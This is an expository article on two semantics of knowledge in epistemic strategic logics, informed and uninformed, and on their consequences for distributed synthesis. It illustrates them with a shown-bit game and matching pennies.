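# Do players know each other's strategies? Two semantics of knowledge in games, and what each means for synthesis

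## Games in which players see only part of what happens

Epistemic strategic logics are formal languages for describing games with incomplete information. Their formulas express what a player knows at a given moment ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge") and what a group of players can bring about whatever the others do. Computer scientists built them by combining the temporal logics that engineers use to check hardware and software with the logic of knowledge. The players are usually parts of a distributed system, such as the processors in a network, and each must act on its own limited view of the whole. Much of the practical interest is in synthesis, where an algorithm constructs programs from a description of what the system must achieve.

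The definitions are few, and one very small game is enough to illustrate them.

### The shown-bit game

The game has two players, a and b, and begins with a bit that neither player chooses. Player a sees the bit and then shows b a digit, 0 or 1, which need not match the bit. Player b sees the digit but never the bit, and his only action is to wait. Nothing changes after a's move.

The standard model for such a game is the *concurrent game structure*, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). It consists of a set of players, a set V of positions, the actions open to each player at each position, a transition function E, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true at each position. The players move at the same time, and a choice of one action for each player is called a *joint action*. E takes the current position and a joint action and returns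 the next position. A game with turns is the special case in which, at each position, all players but one have a single action available. At the start of the shown-bit game, b can only wait, so the two joint actions are (show 0, wait) and (show 1, wait).

The game has six positions. The initial ones are "bit 0" and "bit 1". The others are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the bit and the second is the digit that a showed. For example, E(bit 1, (show 0, wait)) = 10. In these four positions both players can only wait, and the position never changes. The basic fact p, "the bit is 1", is true at bit 1, 10 and 11. The basic fact q, "a has shown a 1", is true at 01 and 11.

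A *history* is a finite sequence ρ = v₀α₁v₁…αₙvₙ of positions and joint actions that starts in an initial position and follows E at every step. An infinite such sequence is a *play*. Before player a moves, there are two histories, each consisting of a single initial position. Immediately after her move there are four, each ending in a different position, so each can be named by its last position.

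| History | The bit | What a shows | What b has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Papers differ on whether a history should include the joint actions. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies* (Belardinelli, Knight, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2021) includes them. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) keeps only the positions, so a player may be unable to tell apart two histories in which she acted differently. The paper adds that a modeller who dislikes this can write the last joint action into the position. The positions 00 to 11 already include it, so the four histories are the same under either convention.

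The model represents what a player can see by her *observation relation*, an equivalence relation on positions and actions. For player a, v ∼_a v′ means that she cannot tell v from v′. In the shown-bit game, a can tell everything apart, but b cannot tell bit 0 from bit 1, 00 from 10, or 01 from 11.

*Synchronous perfect recall* extends the relation from positions to histories. We write ρ ∼_b ρ′ if the two histories have the same length and b cannot tell their positions apart at any step. Recall is perfect because b remembers everything he has observed. If a later covered up her digit, b would still remember it. Recall is synchronous because, as van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) explain in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, a player can work out the time by counting his observations. So b never confuses the history 11 with the longer one in which both players have waited another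 round, even though both end in the same position.

The relation groups histories that look alike to a player into classes. Before a's move, b has one class, {bit 0, bit 1}. After it, he has two: {00, 10}, where he has seen a 0, and {01, 11}, where he has seen a 1. For a, each history is in its own class.

### Strategies and what comes of them

A *strategy* is a function σ that maps every history to an action. Player a has four strategies. In the truthful one, she shows 0 after the history bit 0, shows 1 after the history bit 1, and waits from then on. In the others, she always shows the opposite of the bit, always shows 0, or always shows 1.

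Some functions of this kind are impossible for a player to carry out, because she cannot react to a difference she does not see. A strategy σ for a is *uniform* if σ(ρ) = σ(ρ′) whenever ρ ∼_a ρ′. All four of a's strategies are uniform, since she sees the bit. If the rules hid it from her, only "always 0" and "always 1" would be uniform. Likewise, if the rules let b guess the bit at the end, a uniform strategy would have him make the same guess after 00 as after 10.

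An *assignment* χ is a partial function from players to strategies. In the logics, it also assigns strategies to variables. The *outcomes* of χ from a history ρ, written Out(χ, ρ), are the plays that continue ρ with each player in χ's domain following the strategy χ assigns them. If χ gives a the truthful strategy and has b wait, the only outcome from bit 1 is the play that goes to 11 and stays there. If χ instead assigns a no strategy, there are two outcomes from bit 1, one through 10 and one through 11, because nothing fixes what she does.

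### Time and knowledge

Temporal operators describe how facts change along a play. "Next φ" holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these operators with "and", "or" and "not". In the play where the bit is 1 and a shows it truthfully, "always p" holds at the start because the bit never changes. "Next q" and "(not q) until q" also hold at the start, but "always q" fails because a has not yet shown anything.

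A player knows something if it is true in every history that the player cannot rule out. In the form that Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues use in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (2017), the knowledge operator K is defined so that K_b φ holds in a history ρ if φ holds in every history ρ′ with ρ′ ∼_b ρ.

In the history 11, K_b q holds because a has shown a 1 in both histories in b's class, {01, 11}. K_b p fails because the bit is 0 in 01. K_a p holds. The operators can also be nested. In 11, player a knows that b does not know the bit. Player b knows that a knows the bit's value, because a has seen it in both histories in b's class.

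An *epistemic temporal specification* is a requirement that combines the two kinds of operator. Van der Meyden and Vardi give the typical example of a program that must acknowledge a message as soon as it knows that the message has arrived ("always (K received → ack)"). Plain temporal logic can relate the acknowledgement to the arrival, but it cannot express this rule because it has no operator for what the program knows.

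### A team against its environment

Synthesis is older than any of these logics. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alonzo Church, who posed the problem in the 1950s for a single program that reads inputs and must produce outputs satisfying a logical formula. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game in which the environment chooses the inputs and a controller chooses the outputs.

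Synthesis is treated as a game because a specification can be satisfiable, meaning that some course of events makes it true, even when no program can guarantee it. Van der Meyden and Vardi recall that the early methods of program synthesis extracted a program from a proof of satisfiability. That is enough for a closed system, which interacts with nothing outside itself, but for an open system the resulting program may cope with only some of the things its environment can do. The shown-bit game illustrates both problems. The specification "next p" is satisfiable, because the bit may be 1, but no strategy of a's can guarantee it. The specification "next (q if and only if p)", which requires a's digit to match the bit, is satisfied when the bit is 1 and a always shows 1, but that strategy fails when the environment supplies a 0. The truthful strategy works in both cases, and working in all cases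 is what it means to win against an opponent. Designers treat the environment as an adversary, even though it need not be hostile, because they want a guarantee that holds for every behaviour its rules allow.

*Distributed synthesis* is the same task for several programs at once. In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), Finkbeiner and Schewe start from a diagram of which processes communicate with which, including the environment as a special process, and look for a finite-state program for each process so that the programs together satisfy the specification. In *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015), Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard ask whether, for a given game and winning condition, there is a uniform strategy for each player such that every play that follows all of them is winning. In their model, the players choose their actions, and then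 Nature (the environment) picks one of the positions that those actions allow. In the shown-bit game, Nature's only move is to set the bit.

The players form a team because they share one specification, and a single designer works out all their strategies before play begins. The problem is hard because each player must act on a private view. Success is usually judged from the designer's point of view, so the strategies must satisfy the specification, but the players need not be able to tell that it has been satisfied.

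Two families of logic can express such questions as formulas. Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in the set A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do. Strategy Logic has variables for the strategies themselves, so a formula can begin "there is a strategy x" and then bind x to one or more players. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman devised it for two players taking turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to many players moving at once. In the version of Berthon and colleagues, distributed synthesis for a specification ψ is a single sentence saying that there are strategies x₁, …, xₙ, each uniform for its player, such that every outcome satisfies ψ once the players adopt them.

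### When an algorithm can find the answer

A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if one algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer. For synthesis, the input is a game and a specification, and the answer is whether suitable strategies exist. An algorithm cannot try every strategy, because a strategy prescribes an action after histories of every length, and a game in which choices recur has infinitely many strategies. For temporal specifications, a computer could still test finite-memory programs one by one. That search ends if it finds a team of programs that works and otherwise runs forever, so a designer still waiting for a result cannot tell whether to wait longer. A decision procedure also halts when the answer is no, and the designer then knows to add a sensor or a channel, or to weaken the requirement. When the answer is yes, the procedures for distributed games usually produce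 the finite-state programs as well.

Distributed synthesis for teams of two or more players is undecidable in general, even when the specification contains no knowledge operators. No algorithm solves every instance, so much research has gone into finding classes of games that some algorithm can solve. Researchers are still working out which cases are decidable. In November 2026 Bollig and colleagues proved undecidability for two processes that exchange messages in rounds over unreliable links, even though at least one message arrives in each round. Berthon and colleagues identify two main ways to restore decidability, both of which restrict who sees what.

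A game has *hierarchical information* if the players can be put in an order a₁, …, aₙ such that whatever aᵢ can tell apart, aᵢ₊₁ can too; formally, ∼_{aᵢ₊₁} ⊆ ∼_{aᵢ}. Security clearances work this way, since each level sees everything the level below it sees and perhaps more. The shown-bit game has hierarchical information, with b first and a second. A game in which two players each hold a bit hidden from the other does not. Berwanger and colleagues relax the condition slightly for players with perfect recall, requiring only that the better-informed player can always infer the other's signal from what she has observed so far.

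A game has *public actions* if every player can tell any two actions apart, whoever performs them; formally, each observation relation, restricted to actions, is the identity. Poker is an example, since everyone sees the bets while the cards stay hidden, and Belardinelli and colleagues also mention bridge, Battleships and auctions. The shown-bit game has public actions too, because b sees the digit that a shows and a sees b wait. Player b is uncertain only about where the game began.

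If a uses the truthful strategy and b sees a 1, the history 01 matches everything b has observed, although a's strategy can never produce it. Whether b knows the bit depends on whether 01 still counts as possible.

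## Two meanings of "player a knows"

Some logical systems keep 01 among the histories b considers possible, while others drop it because a's strategy rules it out. Logicians often make this choice without mentioning it.

### The two clauses

A history v₀α₁v₁…αₙvₙ is *consistent* with an assignment χ if every player who has a strategy in χ followed it at every step. Formally, αᵢ₊₁(c) = χ(c)(v₀α₁…vᵢ) for each i < n and each player c in χ's domain. When χ assigns player a the truthful strategy, 00 and 11 are consistent with χ, while 01 and 10 are not.

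The two definitions of K differ in one condition:

- *Uninformed semantics*: K_b φ holds in ρ if φ holds in every history ρ′ with ρ′ ∼_b ρ.
- *Informed semantics*: K_b φ holds in ρ if φ holds in every history ρ′ with ρ′ ∼_b ρ that is consistent with χ.

Maubert and Murano (2018) introduced these names in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*. The uninformed clause is the definition of K used so far, which comes from logics without strategies and does not use χ. In the informed clause, χ covers the players whose strategies the designer chooses, but not the environment. An informed b therefore knows how a responds to each bit, but is not told which bit the environment supplied. For now, φ is a statement about the current position. A statement about the future raises another question, because the strategies also determine what happens next.

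Suppose the bit is 1 and a is truthful, so the history after her move is 11. Under the uninformed clause, b's class is still {01, 11}, so K_b p fails. Under the informed clause, 01 is excluded because the truthful strategy prescribes "show 0" when the bit is 0. This leaves only 11, so K_b p holds. Before a moves, b does not know the bit under either clause, because no one has acted yet and both initial histories are consistent with every strategy.

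What an informed b learns depends on which of her four strategies a uses.

| a's strategy | Histories it can produce | Informed b on seeing a 0 | Informed b on seeing a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 00, 11 | knows the bit is 0 | knows the bit is 1 |
| Opposite of the bit | 01, 10 | knows the bit is 1 | knows the bit is 0 |
| Always 0 | 00, 10 | does not know the bit | never happens |
| Always 1 | 01, 11 | never happens | does not know the bit |

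An uninformed b does not know the bit in any of these cases. An informed b learns as much from a systematic liar as from an honest player, and learns nothing only when the digit does not depend on the bit.

Seeing every action is a different assumption from knowing every strategy, because b must get the strategy itself from outside the game. If he sees a 1, he can rule out "always 0", but the other three strategies remain possible. *Synthesis of Winning Strategies for Interaction under Partial Information* (Puchala, 2013) makes the same point with a game in which the environment moves to one of two positions and player 2, who sees which, responds with one of two actions. Player 1 sees the action but not the position, so he cannot work out what player 2 would have done in the other position.

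*Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies* also covers cases in between. It assigns each player a the set A_a of players whose strategies she is informed of, and she discards only the histories inconsistent with those strategies. This gives the uninformed clause when every set is empty, and the informed clause when each set contains all the players whose strategies the designer chooses. Suppose a third player c joins the shown-bit game and sees the same digit as b, and a has told only b which strategy she uses. If a is truthful, b learns the bit and c never does. No strategy of a's can achieve this under the uninformed or the informed clause, because b and c have seen the same things and would know the same things about the bit.

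### What a strategy can achieve under each reading

Suppose a designer wants b to find out the bit, so the specification is "eventually (K_b p or K_b not p)". Under the informed reading, the truthful strategy and the strategy of always showing the opposite both guarantee this, because b knows the bit after one step whichever value the environment supplies. Under the uninformed reading, no strategy of a's works. After her move, b's class contains one history in which the bit is 0 and one in which it is 1, and nothing that happens later can separate them.

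Now suppose b is an eavesdropper and the designer wants the bit to stay secret. The specification is "always (not K_b p and not K_b not p)". Under the uninformed reading, all four strategies satisfy it, including the truthful one. A synthesis procedure based on this reading might therefore return a program that displays the secret, and anyone who knew the program could read the bit off the display. Under the informed reading, only "always 0" and "always 1" satisfy the specification.

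The two readings also pose different problems for the designer. Under the uninformed reading, a play satisfies or violates a specification regardless of the strategies that produced it, so the designer can fix the set of good plays in advance and look for strategies that produce only those plays. Puchala calls this the *strategy problem*. Under the informed reading, whether a play is good can depend on the strategies. Suppose the bit is 1 and a shows a 1. If a is truthful, b comes to know the bit. If a always shows 1, b does not, although the play is the same. What b knows when the bit is 1 depends on what a would have done had it been 0, so the designer cannot settle a's behaviour in one play without considering the others. Puchala calls the search for strategies under the informed reading the *realizability problem*.

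The two semantics give the same result for specifications without knowledge operators, provided that both require the same uniform strategies. Suppose the rules let b guess the bit at the end, and the team wins if he is right. If a is truthful and b repeats her digit, the team wins every play. Player b relies on a's strategy, since his guess would be worthless without it, but under the uninformed clause he still does not know the bit. Puchala draws this distinction between relying on a strategy and knowing it. A team that has agreed on its strategies beforehand can always rely on them, but whether its members also know what follows from the agreement depends on the meaning of K.

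### When success under one reading carries over to the other

The informed clause quantifies over fewer histories than the uninformed one, so it is easier to satisfy. How the two semantics compare in general therefore depends on where K appears in the specification.

We can restate the clauses in terms of plays. Given a set R of plays, K_b φ holds at step i of a play π if φ holds at step i of every play in R that has looked the same to b as π up to then. R contains all plays of the game under the uninformed reading, and only those that follow χ from the beginning under the informed reading. This also covers temporal operators inside K, where each reading takes the possible futures from its own R.

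An occurrence of K is *positive* if it stands under an even number of negations, where "φ → ψ" counts as "(not φ) or ψ". Suppose every K in a specification is positive. The claim is that if the specification holds uninformed at some step of a play that follows χ, it also holds informed at that step. The proof first moves the negations inward until they apply only to basic facts, and then goes through the formula from the inside out:

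1. A basic fact, or its negation, depends only on the current position, so the reading makes no difference.
2. "And", "or" and the temporal operators combine statements about the same play. If the claim is true of the parts, it is true of the whole.
3. If K_b ψ holds uninformed, then ψ holds uninformed in every play that looks the same to b so far. Some of these plays follow χ, and by the claim for ψ, ψ holds informed in each of them. Those are all the plays that the informed clause considers, so K_b ψ holds informed.

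Strategies that guarantee a positive specification under the uninformed reading therefore also guarantee it under the informed one. The converse fails for some positive specifications, such as "b eventually knows the bit".

A negated K reverses the direction. "Not K_b φ" means that b considers some history possible in which φ fails. The histories that an informed player considers possible are a subset of those that an uninformed player does, so the uninformed player also considers any such history possible, but the converse can fail. Therefore, when every K stands under an odd number of negations, success under the informed reading implies success under the uninformed one, but not always the reverse. For example, the truthful strategy meets the secrecy specification only under the uninformed reading.

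Practical rules often contain K in both roles. Suppose that in every round after seeing the digit b can raise a flag, and that a is truthful. Consider two requirements on him:

- *Raise the flag only if you know that the bit is 1.* Here K is positive. Puchala gives a requirement of this form for safety-critical actions, which a controller should perform only when it knows that they are safe.
- *Raise the flag whenever you know that the bit is 1.* Here K stands to the left of the arrow, so it is negated. The acknowledgement rule of van der Meyden and Vardi, "always (K received → ack)", has the same form.

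Under the uninformed reading, b never knows that the bit is 1, so to satisfy both requirements he must never raise the flag. Under the informed reading, he must raise it after seeing a 1. Each solution fails under the other reading, so neither reading is the cautious choice for a rule like this, and the designer has to decide what information b actually has.

### Who uses which reading

Research on synthesis from epistemic temporal specifications has used the informed reading since van der Meyden and Vardi, though this is easy to miss because their specifications do not mention strategies and their clause for K looks like the ordinary one. The restriction on K comes from the system in which they evaluate it. A joint *protocol*, their term for a tuple of strategies that may leave several actions open, generates the set of runs in which every agent acts as its protocol requires. The protocol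 *realizes* a specification if the specification holds at the start of every run in that set. K also ranges only over that set, so the agents never consider a run in which one of them departs from the protocol. Van der Meyden and Wilke used the same definition in 2005 to study synthesis for several players.

Logics that mention strategies explicitly adopted the uninformed semantics instead. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators to ATL in 2003, producing alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). According to *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026), they placed the epistemic part on top of the existing semantics of ATL. Whether a player knows something depends on a relation between game states that does not take strategies into account. Later epistemic versions of ATL and Strategy Logic did the same, and when Maubert and Murano surveyed the field in 2018, every such extension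 they knew of was uninformed. The 2026 paper still uses ATEL, applying it to games in which one player moves through a graph while an opponent sabotages it.

According to Maubert and Murano, Puchala observed in 2010 that the synthesis problem of van der Meyden and his co-authors uses the informed semantics. Van der Meyden and Wilke had shown this problem to be undecidable for games with hierarchical information, and Puchala sketched a proof that it becomes decidable for these games with the uninformed semantics. In 2014 Huang and van der Meyden, in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge*, added "strategic" agents to a temporal epistemic logic to express what players could deduce if they knew the strategies of some of the others. In 2015 Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat studied two knowledge-like operators, one for each reading, but did not apply them to distributed synthesis. In 2018 Maubert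 and Murano named the two readings and set out who was using which.

Since then authors have tended to state their choice. *Epistemic JAADL* (Liu, Liang and Liu, 2023) presents a logic of what teams can achieve when their members may hold false beliefs, and explicitly adopts the uninformed semantics. *Knowledge-Based Strategies for Multi-Agent Teams Playing Against Nature* (Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg, 2021) studies strategy synthesis for a team and lists whether the players know each other's strategies among its modelling assumptions. Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg start with players who don't know each other's strategies and can't see each other's actions, because they expect knowledge about other players' knowledge to help most when uncertainty is greatest. Their work is an exception to the rule that synthesis goes with the informed reading, although knowledge has a different role in it.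 Knowledge serves as the memory on which a strategy bases its actions, and the objectives they analyse are to reach good positions or avoid bad ones.

### Which situations suit each reading

The informed reading suits players who have chosen their strategies together and can use what they agreed. Maubert and Murano mention players who collaborate and can communicate. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* gives the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which a player who knows how her partners choose their actions can infer information from those actions. The reading assumes that the strategies are *common knowledge*: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

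The uninformed reading suits players who do not cooperate or cannot tell each other their strategies. It may also suit a team because, as Maubert and Murano point out, each component in many distributed systems receives only its own program. Such a component gets only the reading itself from a sensor, even if the designer could infer much more from it. Puchala is even more sceptical about attributing knowledge to a controller, which merely sends and receives signals. He calls the choice "a design decision that depends on the situation at hand".

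When it is unclear which reading applies, the choice can depend on whether K is positive or negated. If the designer wants a player to learn something, the uninformed reading is safer, because a strategy that succeeds under it succeeds under both. If the designer wants a secret kept, the informed reading is safer, because the strategy must then hide the secret even from an eavesdropper who knows the strategy.

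The informed test may be too strict for cryptography, however. Both readings assume that players draw every logical consequence of what they know, however much computation that takes. Puchala gives the example of a system that always uses RSA encryption. A player who knows the public key also "knows" the private key, because the public key determines it, although no computer could find it in a reasonable time. In the same sense, an informed eavesdropper who knows how the players encrypt their messages can know the content of an encrypted message. A protocol that is secure in practice can therefore fail the specification "b never knows the message".

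### Knowing one's own strategy

Under a literal reading of the uninformed clause, a player knows neither her own strategy nor anyone else's. Suppose player a can open or shut a valve. The game has three positions, start, open and shut, and a cannot tell open from shut. Histories record only positions, as in Maubert and Murano's logic. If a's strategy is to open the valve, the history after her move is (start, open). She cannot distinguish it from (start, shut), so she does not know that the valve is open, even though she has just opened it.

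Maubert and Murano defend this reading for some cases. A player may carry out a strategy one step at a time, without access to what it would have prescribed in other plays. She then cannot check whether her strategy would have produced a history that she considers possible. They concede that it also seems natural for a player to know her own strategy, and they show how to restore that knowledge within the uninformed semantics. They use Puchala's idea that, under synchronous perfect recall, it is enough for a player to remember her own actions.

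To see why, put the joint actions back into the histories. Write ρ ∼′_a ρ′ if a cannot distinguish the positions at any step and also took the same action in both histories at every step. Let σ be a uniform strategy for a, and suppose that ρ is consistent with a playing σ. If ρ ∼′_a ρ′, then ρ′ is consistent with it too:

1. At each step i, the parts of ρ and ρ′ up to i look the same to a, because she remembers everything she has observed.
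2. Since σ is uniform, it prescribes the same action after both.
3. In ρ, that is the action a took. She took the same action in ρ′, so there too she did what σ prescribes.

A player who remembers her actions has therefore already ruled out every history in which she broke her strategy. Conversely, a player who knows her strategy can reconstruct her actions. If two histories look the same to a and are both consistent with σ, then σ prescribed the same action at each step of both, so a took the same actions in both. Along any play in which a follows σ, the two assumptions therefore leave the same set of histories. In the valve example, either assumption rules out (start, shut).

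The argument is about what has already happened. A player who knows her strategy knows what she will do next, but a player who only remembers her past actions might not.

Where histories contain only positions, Maubert and Murano write the last joint action into the position, as mentioned earlier. They then refine each player's observation relation so that she can tell apart positions that record different actions of her own. After this change, a game keeps its hierarchical information only if better-informed players see all the actions of less informed ones, because each player must be able to distinguish everything that the players below her can.

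Other logics grant a player knowledge of her own strategy by definition. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025), the set of players whose strategies a is informed of always includes a. Liu and colleagues call their semantics uninformed, but their clause for beliefs about whole plays also holds player i's own strategy fixed while she considers every combination of strategies the others might use. "Uninformed" can thus mean ignorant of all strategies or only of other players' strategies.

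Puchala's equivalence depends on player a using one strategy throughout, with one fixed way of observing the game. Maubert and Murano's logic allows players to change both during a play. Suppose a opens the valve in the first round and then, before the second, switches to a strategy of shutting it in every round. If she discards all histories that are inconsistent with her present strategy, she discards the real one, because in it she opened the valve. Only the history in which she shut it remains, so she would "know", falsely, that she shut it. If she relied on her memory of her own actions instead, she would correctly conclude that she opened it.

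It is unclear what knowing a strategy should mean once players can change strategies. A player might know only the current strategy and suppose that it has been in use from the start, or she might know the whole sequence of strategies. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* describes both options but avoids choosing between them by restricting the logic so that players cannot change strategies after the start. Maubert and Murano let players change strategies, but left open how far their methods extend to players who know their own strategies.

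## Knowing what others will do, and acting on it

In the shown-bit game, an informed b uses a's strategy to work out something that has already happened. A strategy also determines what a player will do next, so someone who knows it can predict her moves and plan around them. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* presents Strategy Logic with Knowledge (SLK), which covers both uses, and illustrates it with matching pennies.

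### Two hidden coins

Each of two players has a coin that the other cannot see. Player 1 places hers heads or tails up, and then player 2 does the same with his. The positions are start, H, T, HH, HT, TH and TT, with player 1's coin written first. Each position can be reached in only one way, so these names also serve for histories. The fact m, "the coins match", is true at HH and TT. Player 1 cannot tell HH from HT, or TH from TT. Player 2 cannot tell H from T, HH from TH, or HT from TT. There is no environment, so the two strategies determine the whole play.

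An SLK sentence starts with quantifiers over strategies. A *group binding* then gives every player one of those strategies, all at once, and only temporal and knowledge operators come after it. In this language, the sentence for distributed synthesis is

∃s₁ … ∃sₙ ∀t (a₁, s₁) … (aₙ, sₙ)(e, t) ψ

where a₁, …, aₙ are the team, e is the environment and ψ is the specification. The quantifier over t covers everything the environment might do. A sentence can also join several group bindings with "and", "or" and "not". This allows it to compare what happens under different strategies and to express, for example, that no player would gain by switching.

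The sets A_a, which record whose strategies each player is informed of, are part of the game, not the formula, so the same formula can be true in one game and false in another with identical rules. Between the uninformed and informed extremes, knowledge can be asymmetric. Player 1 may know player 2's strategy while player 2 does not know player 1's. SLK does not even require players to know their own strategies.

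### Knowing the result afterwards and beforehand

Does player 1 know, once both coins are down, whether they match? The following sentence means that she does, whatever strategies the players use:

∀s₁ ∀s₂ (1, s₁)(2, s₂) next next (K₁ m or K₁ not m)

Suppose both players choose heads. The history is HH, which player 1 cannot tell from HT. If she does not know player 2's strategy, she has to allow for both, and the coins match only in HH. If she does know it, she can rule out HT, because his strategy prescribes heads after H. In every case, two histories fit what she has seen. They differ only in player 2's coin, and his strategy rules out exactly one. The sentence is therefore true if player 2 is in A₁ and false otherwise. Player 1 is missing only player 2's choice, which his strategy determines, whereas in the shown-bit game an informed b sometimes learned nothing, because the bit came from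 outside and no strategy determined it.

Now move the knowledge operator to the front, so that the question is what player 1 knows before anyone has moved:

∀s₁ ∀s₂ (1, s₁)(2, s₂) (K₁ next next m or K₁ next next not m)

This should require more knowledge than the previous sentence does, because player 1 can predict the result only if she knows what both players will do.

By contrast, the sentence is true under the usual uninformed clause. In earlier epistemic versions of Strategy Logic, including that of Maubert and Murano, K_a φ holds in a history ρ under an assignment χ if φ holds, under the same χ, in every history that a cannot tell from ρ. At the start there is only one history, so φ is evaluated only there, under the strategies actually in use. Those strategies determine whether the coins will match, so Player 1 "knows" whether they will, although she is supposed to know nobody's strategy.

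She loses this knowledge as the game goes on. If both players choose heads, then under the usual clause she knows at the start that the coins will match, and she still knows it after placing her own coin. Once player 2 has placed his, she no longer knows that they match, because HT looks the same to her as HH. This should be impossible for a player with synchronous perfect recall, because if she knows that something will be true at the next step, she should know that it is true when that step comes.

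The clause combines two incompatible assumptions. It varies the history as if the player knew no strategies, but it keeps the assignment fixed for future play, as if she knew them all.

The fixed assignment is useful for testing uniformity. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, adopted the same clause and used it to express uniformity as a formula, which requires that at every step there is some action c such that player a knows she will play c next. Because the assignment stays fixed while the history varies, the formula compares what her strategy prescribes in all the histories she cannot tell apart, as a test of uniformity must. However, the fixed assignment is wrong as an account of what a player knows about the future.

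Maubert and Murano's logic can avoid the problem. It has an operator that releases a player from her current strategy. If a modeller uses it to release every player inside the K, the statement about the future covers every continuation that the rules allow. Their main theorem applies only to sentences in which K never refers to strategies chosen outside it, so the inconsistency does not affect the theorem.

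### Varying the strategies as well as the history

SLK removes the inconsistency from the clause itself by letting K range over assignments as well as histories. It needs two relations:

- χ ∼_a χ′ if the two assignments give the same strategies to all the players in A_a, and the same values to all variables.
- ρ ∼^χ_a ρ′ if ρ ∼_a ρ′ and both histories are consistent with the strategies that χ gives to the players in A_a.

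K_a φ holds in ρ under χ if φ holds in ρ′ under χ′ for every ρ′ with ρ ∼^χ_a ρ′ and every χ′ with χ ∼_a χ′.

Suppose again that both players choose heads. If player 1 knows her own strategy but not player 2's, she cannot rule out an assignment in which player 2 chooses tails, so at the start she does not know that the coins will match. If she knows player 2's strategy but not her own, she cannot rule out an assignment in which she chooses tails, so she still does not know. If she knows both, only the real assignment is left, and she knows that the coins will match. The next table gives the answers for every possible A₁, with the usual clause for comparison.

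| Player 1 is informed of | Always knows the result at the end | Always knows it before any move |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | no | no |
| Only her own strategy | no | no |
| Only player 2's strategy | yes | no |
| Both strategies | yes | yes |
| Usual uninformed clause | no | yes |

No choice of A₁ produces the bottom row. If player 1 knows only player 2's strategy, she learns the result as soon as she has placed her coin, before he moves.

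When φ contains no further K, K_a φ holds under the new clause if φ holds in every play that has looked the same to a so far and in which the players in A_a follow their strategies throughout. The other players may have done anything that fits her observations, and may do anything the rules allow from now on. As she observes more, the set of such plays can only shrink, so she cannot lose knowledge as she can under the usual clause.

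A player who knows no strategies can still know something about the future, because she knows the rules. Sierra Miranda and Studer, who also let K range over assignments, give the example of a game in which a moves either to a position where p is true or to one where q is true. If b does not know a's strategy, he cannot predict which of p and q will be true, but he knows that one of them will be.

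Under the new clause, if a player in A_a has departed from his strategy in some history, that history is not related to any history, including itself. K_a φ therefore holds there for every φ, even false ones. Such a history can come up when one player reasons about what another knows, although no play from the start reaches it, because everyone follows χ.

### Acting on what one knows

Can player 2 make sure that the coins match? The sentence this time is

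∃s₂ ∀s₁ (2, s₂)(1, s₁) next next m

Assume that player 1 is in A₂, so player 2 knows her strategy. Intuitively, he can work out which side she has chosen and choose the same one. The ordinary definition of uniformity does not allow this, because he cannot tell H from T and a uniform strategy must therefore choose the same side after both. Whichever side it chooses, one of player 1's strategies defeats it.

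SLK therefore weakens the definition. A strategy σ is uniform for player a under χ if σ(ρ) = σ(ρ′) whenever ρ ∼^χ_a ρ′. The strategy may now prescribe different actions after two histories that look the same to a, as long as the strategies a knows rule out at least one of them. The copying strategy chooses heads after H and tails after T. Any s₁ prescribes one particular coin at the start, so only one of H and T is consistent with it. The copying strategy is therefore uniform for player 2 whichever strategy player 1 uses, and it always produces a match.

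The sentence requires a single s₂ that works against every s₁. If we reverse the quantifiers, so that each s₁ may have its own s₂, player 2 needs no special notion of uniformity. He can use "always heads" against a player who chooses heads and "always tails" against one who chooses tails. *Public and Private Affairs in Strategic Reasoning* examines this reversed sentence for a version of the game in which Alice and Bob choose simultaneously. The sentence is true in ordinary Strategy Logic, as if Alice had announced her strategy before Bob picked his. Fijalkow, Maubert and colleagues call this the "white-box" semantics and propose a "black-box" alternative, in which a strategy introduced by "there is" cannot depend on one introduced by "for all". Under the black-box semantics the sentence is false, and swapping the two quantifiers never changes a sentence's truth. Their logic has no knowledge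 operators, and the semantics of its quantifiers determines whether Bob can use Alice's strategy. In SLK, the set A₂ determines whether player 2 can use player 1's strategy, and player 2 commits to one strategy in advance.

Informing a player in this sense can create an equilibrium. Matching pennies has none unless the players randomise, because the loser would always do better to switch. Suppose player 1 wants the coins to differ, and player 2 knows her strategy. Then "heads" for player 1 and copying for player 2 form an equilibrium. Player 1 loses, but if she switches to tails, player 2 chooses tails as well, even though he cannot see her coin. He knows the strategy she is actually using, even one she has just adopted to beat him, and not only the one she promised to use.

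### Why the test for uniformity has to wait

Other logics with imperfect information specify uniformity when they introduce a strategy. Maubert and Murano, like Berthon and colleagues, write the observation relation on the quantifier, as in "there is a strategy x that is uniform for observation o". SLK cannot do this, because ∼^χ_a depends on the strategies that the other players are using. In the sentence about player 2, s₂ comes before s₁, so when s₂ is introduced, nothing yet determines whether the copying strategy may distinguish H from T.

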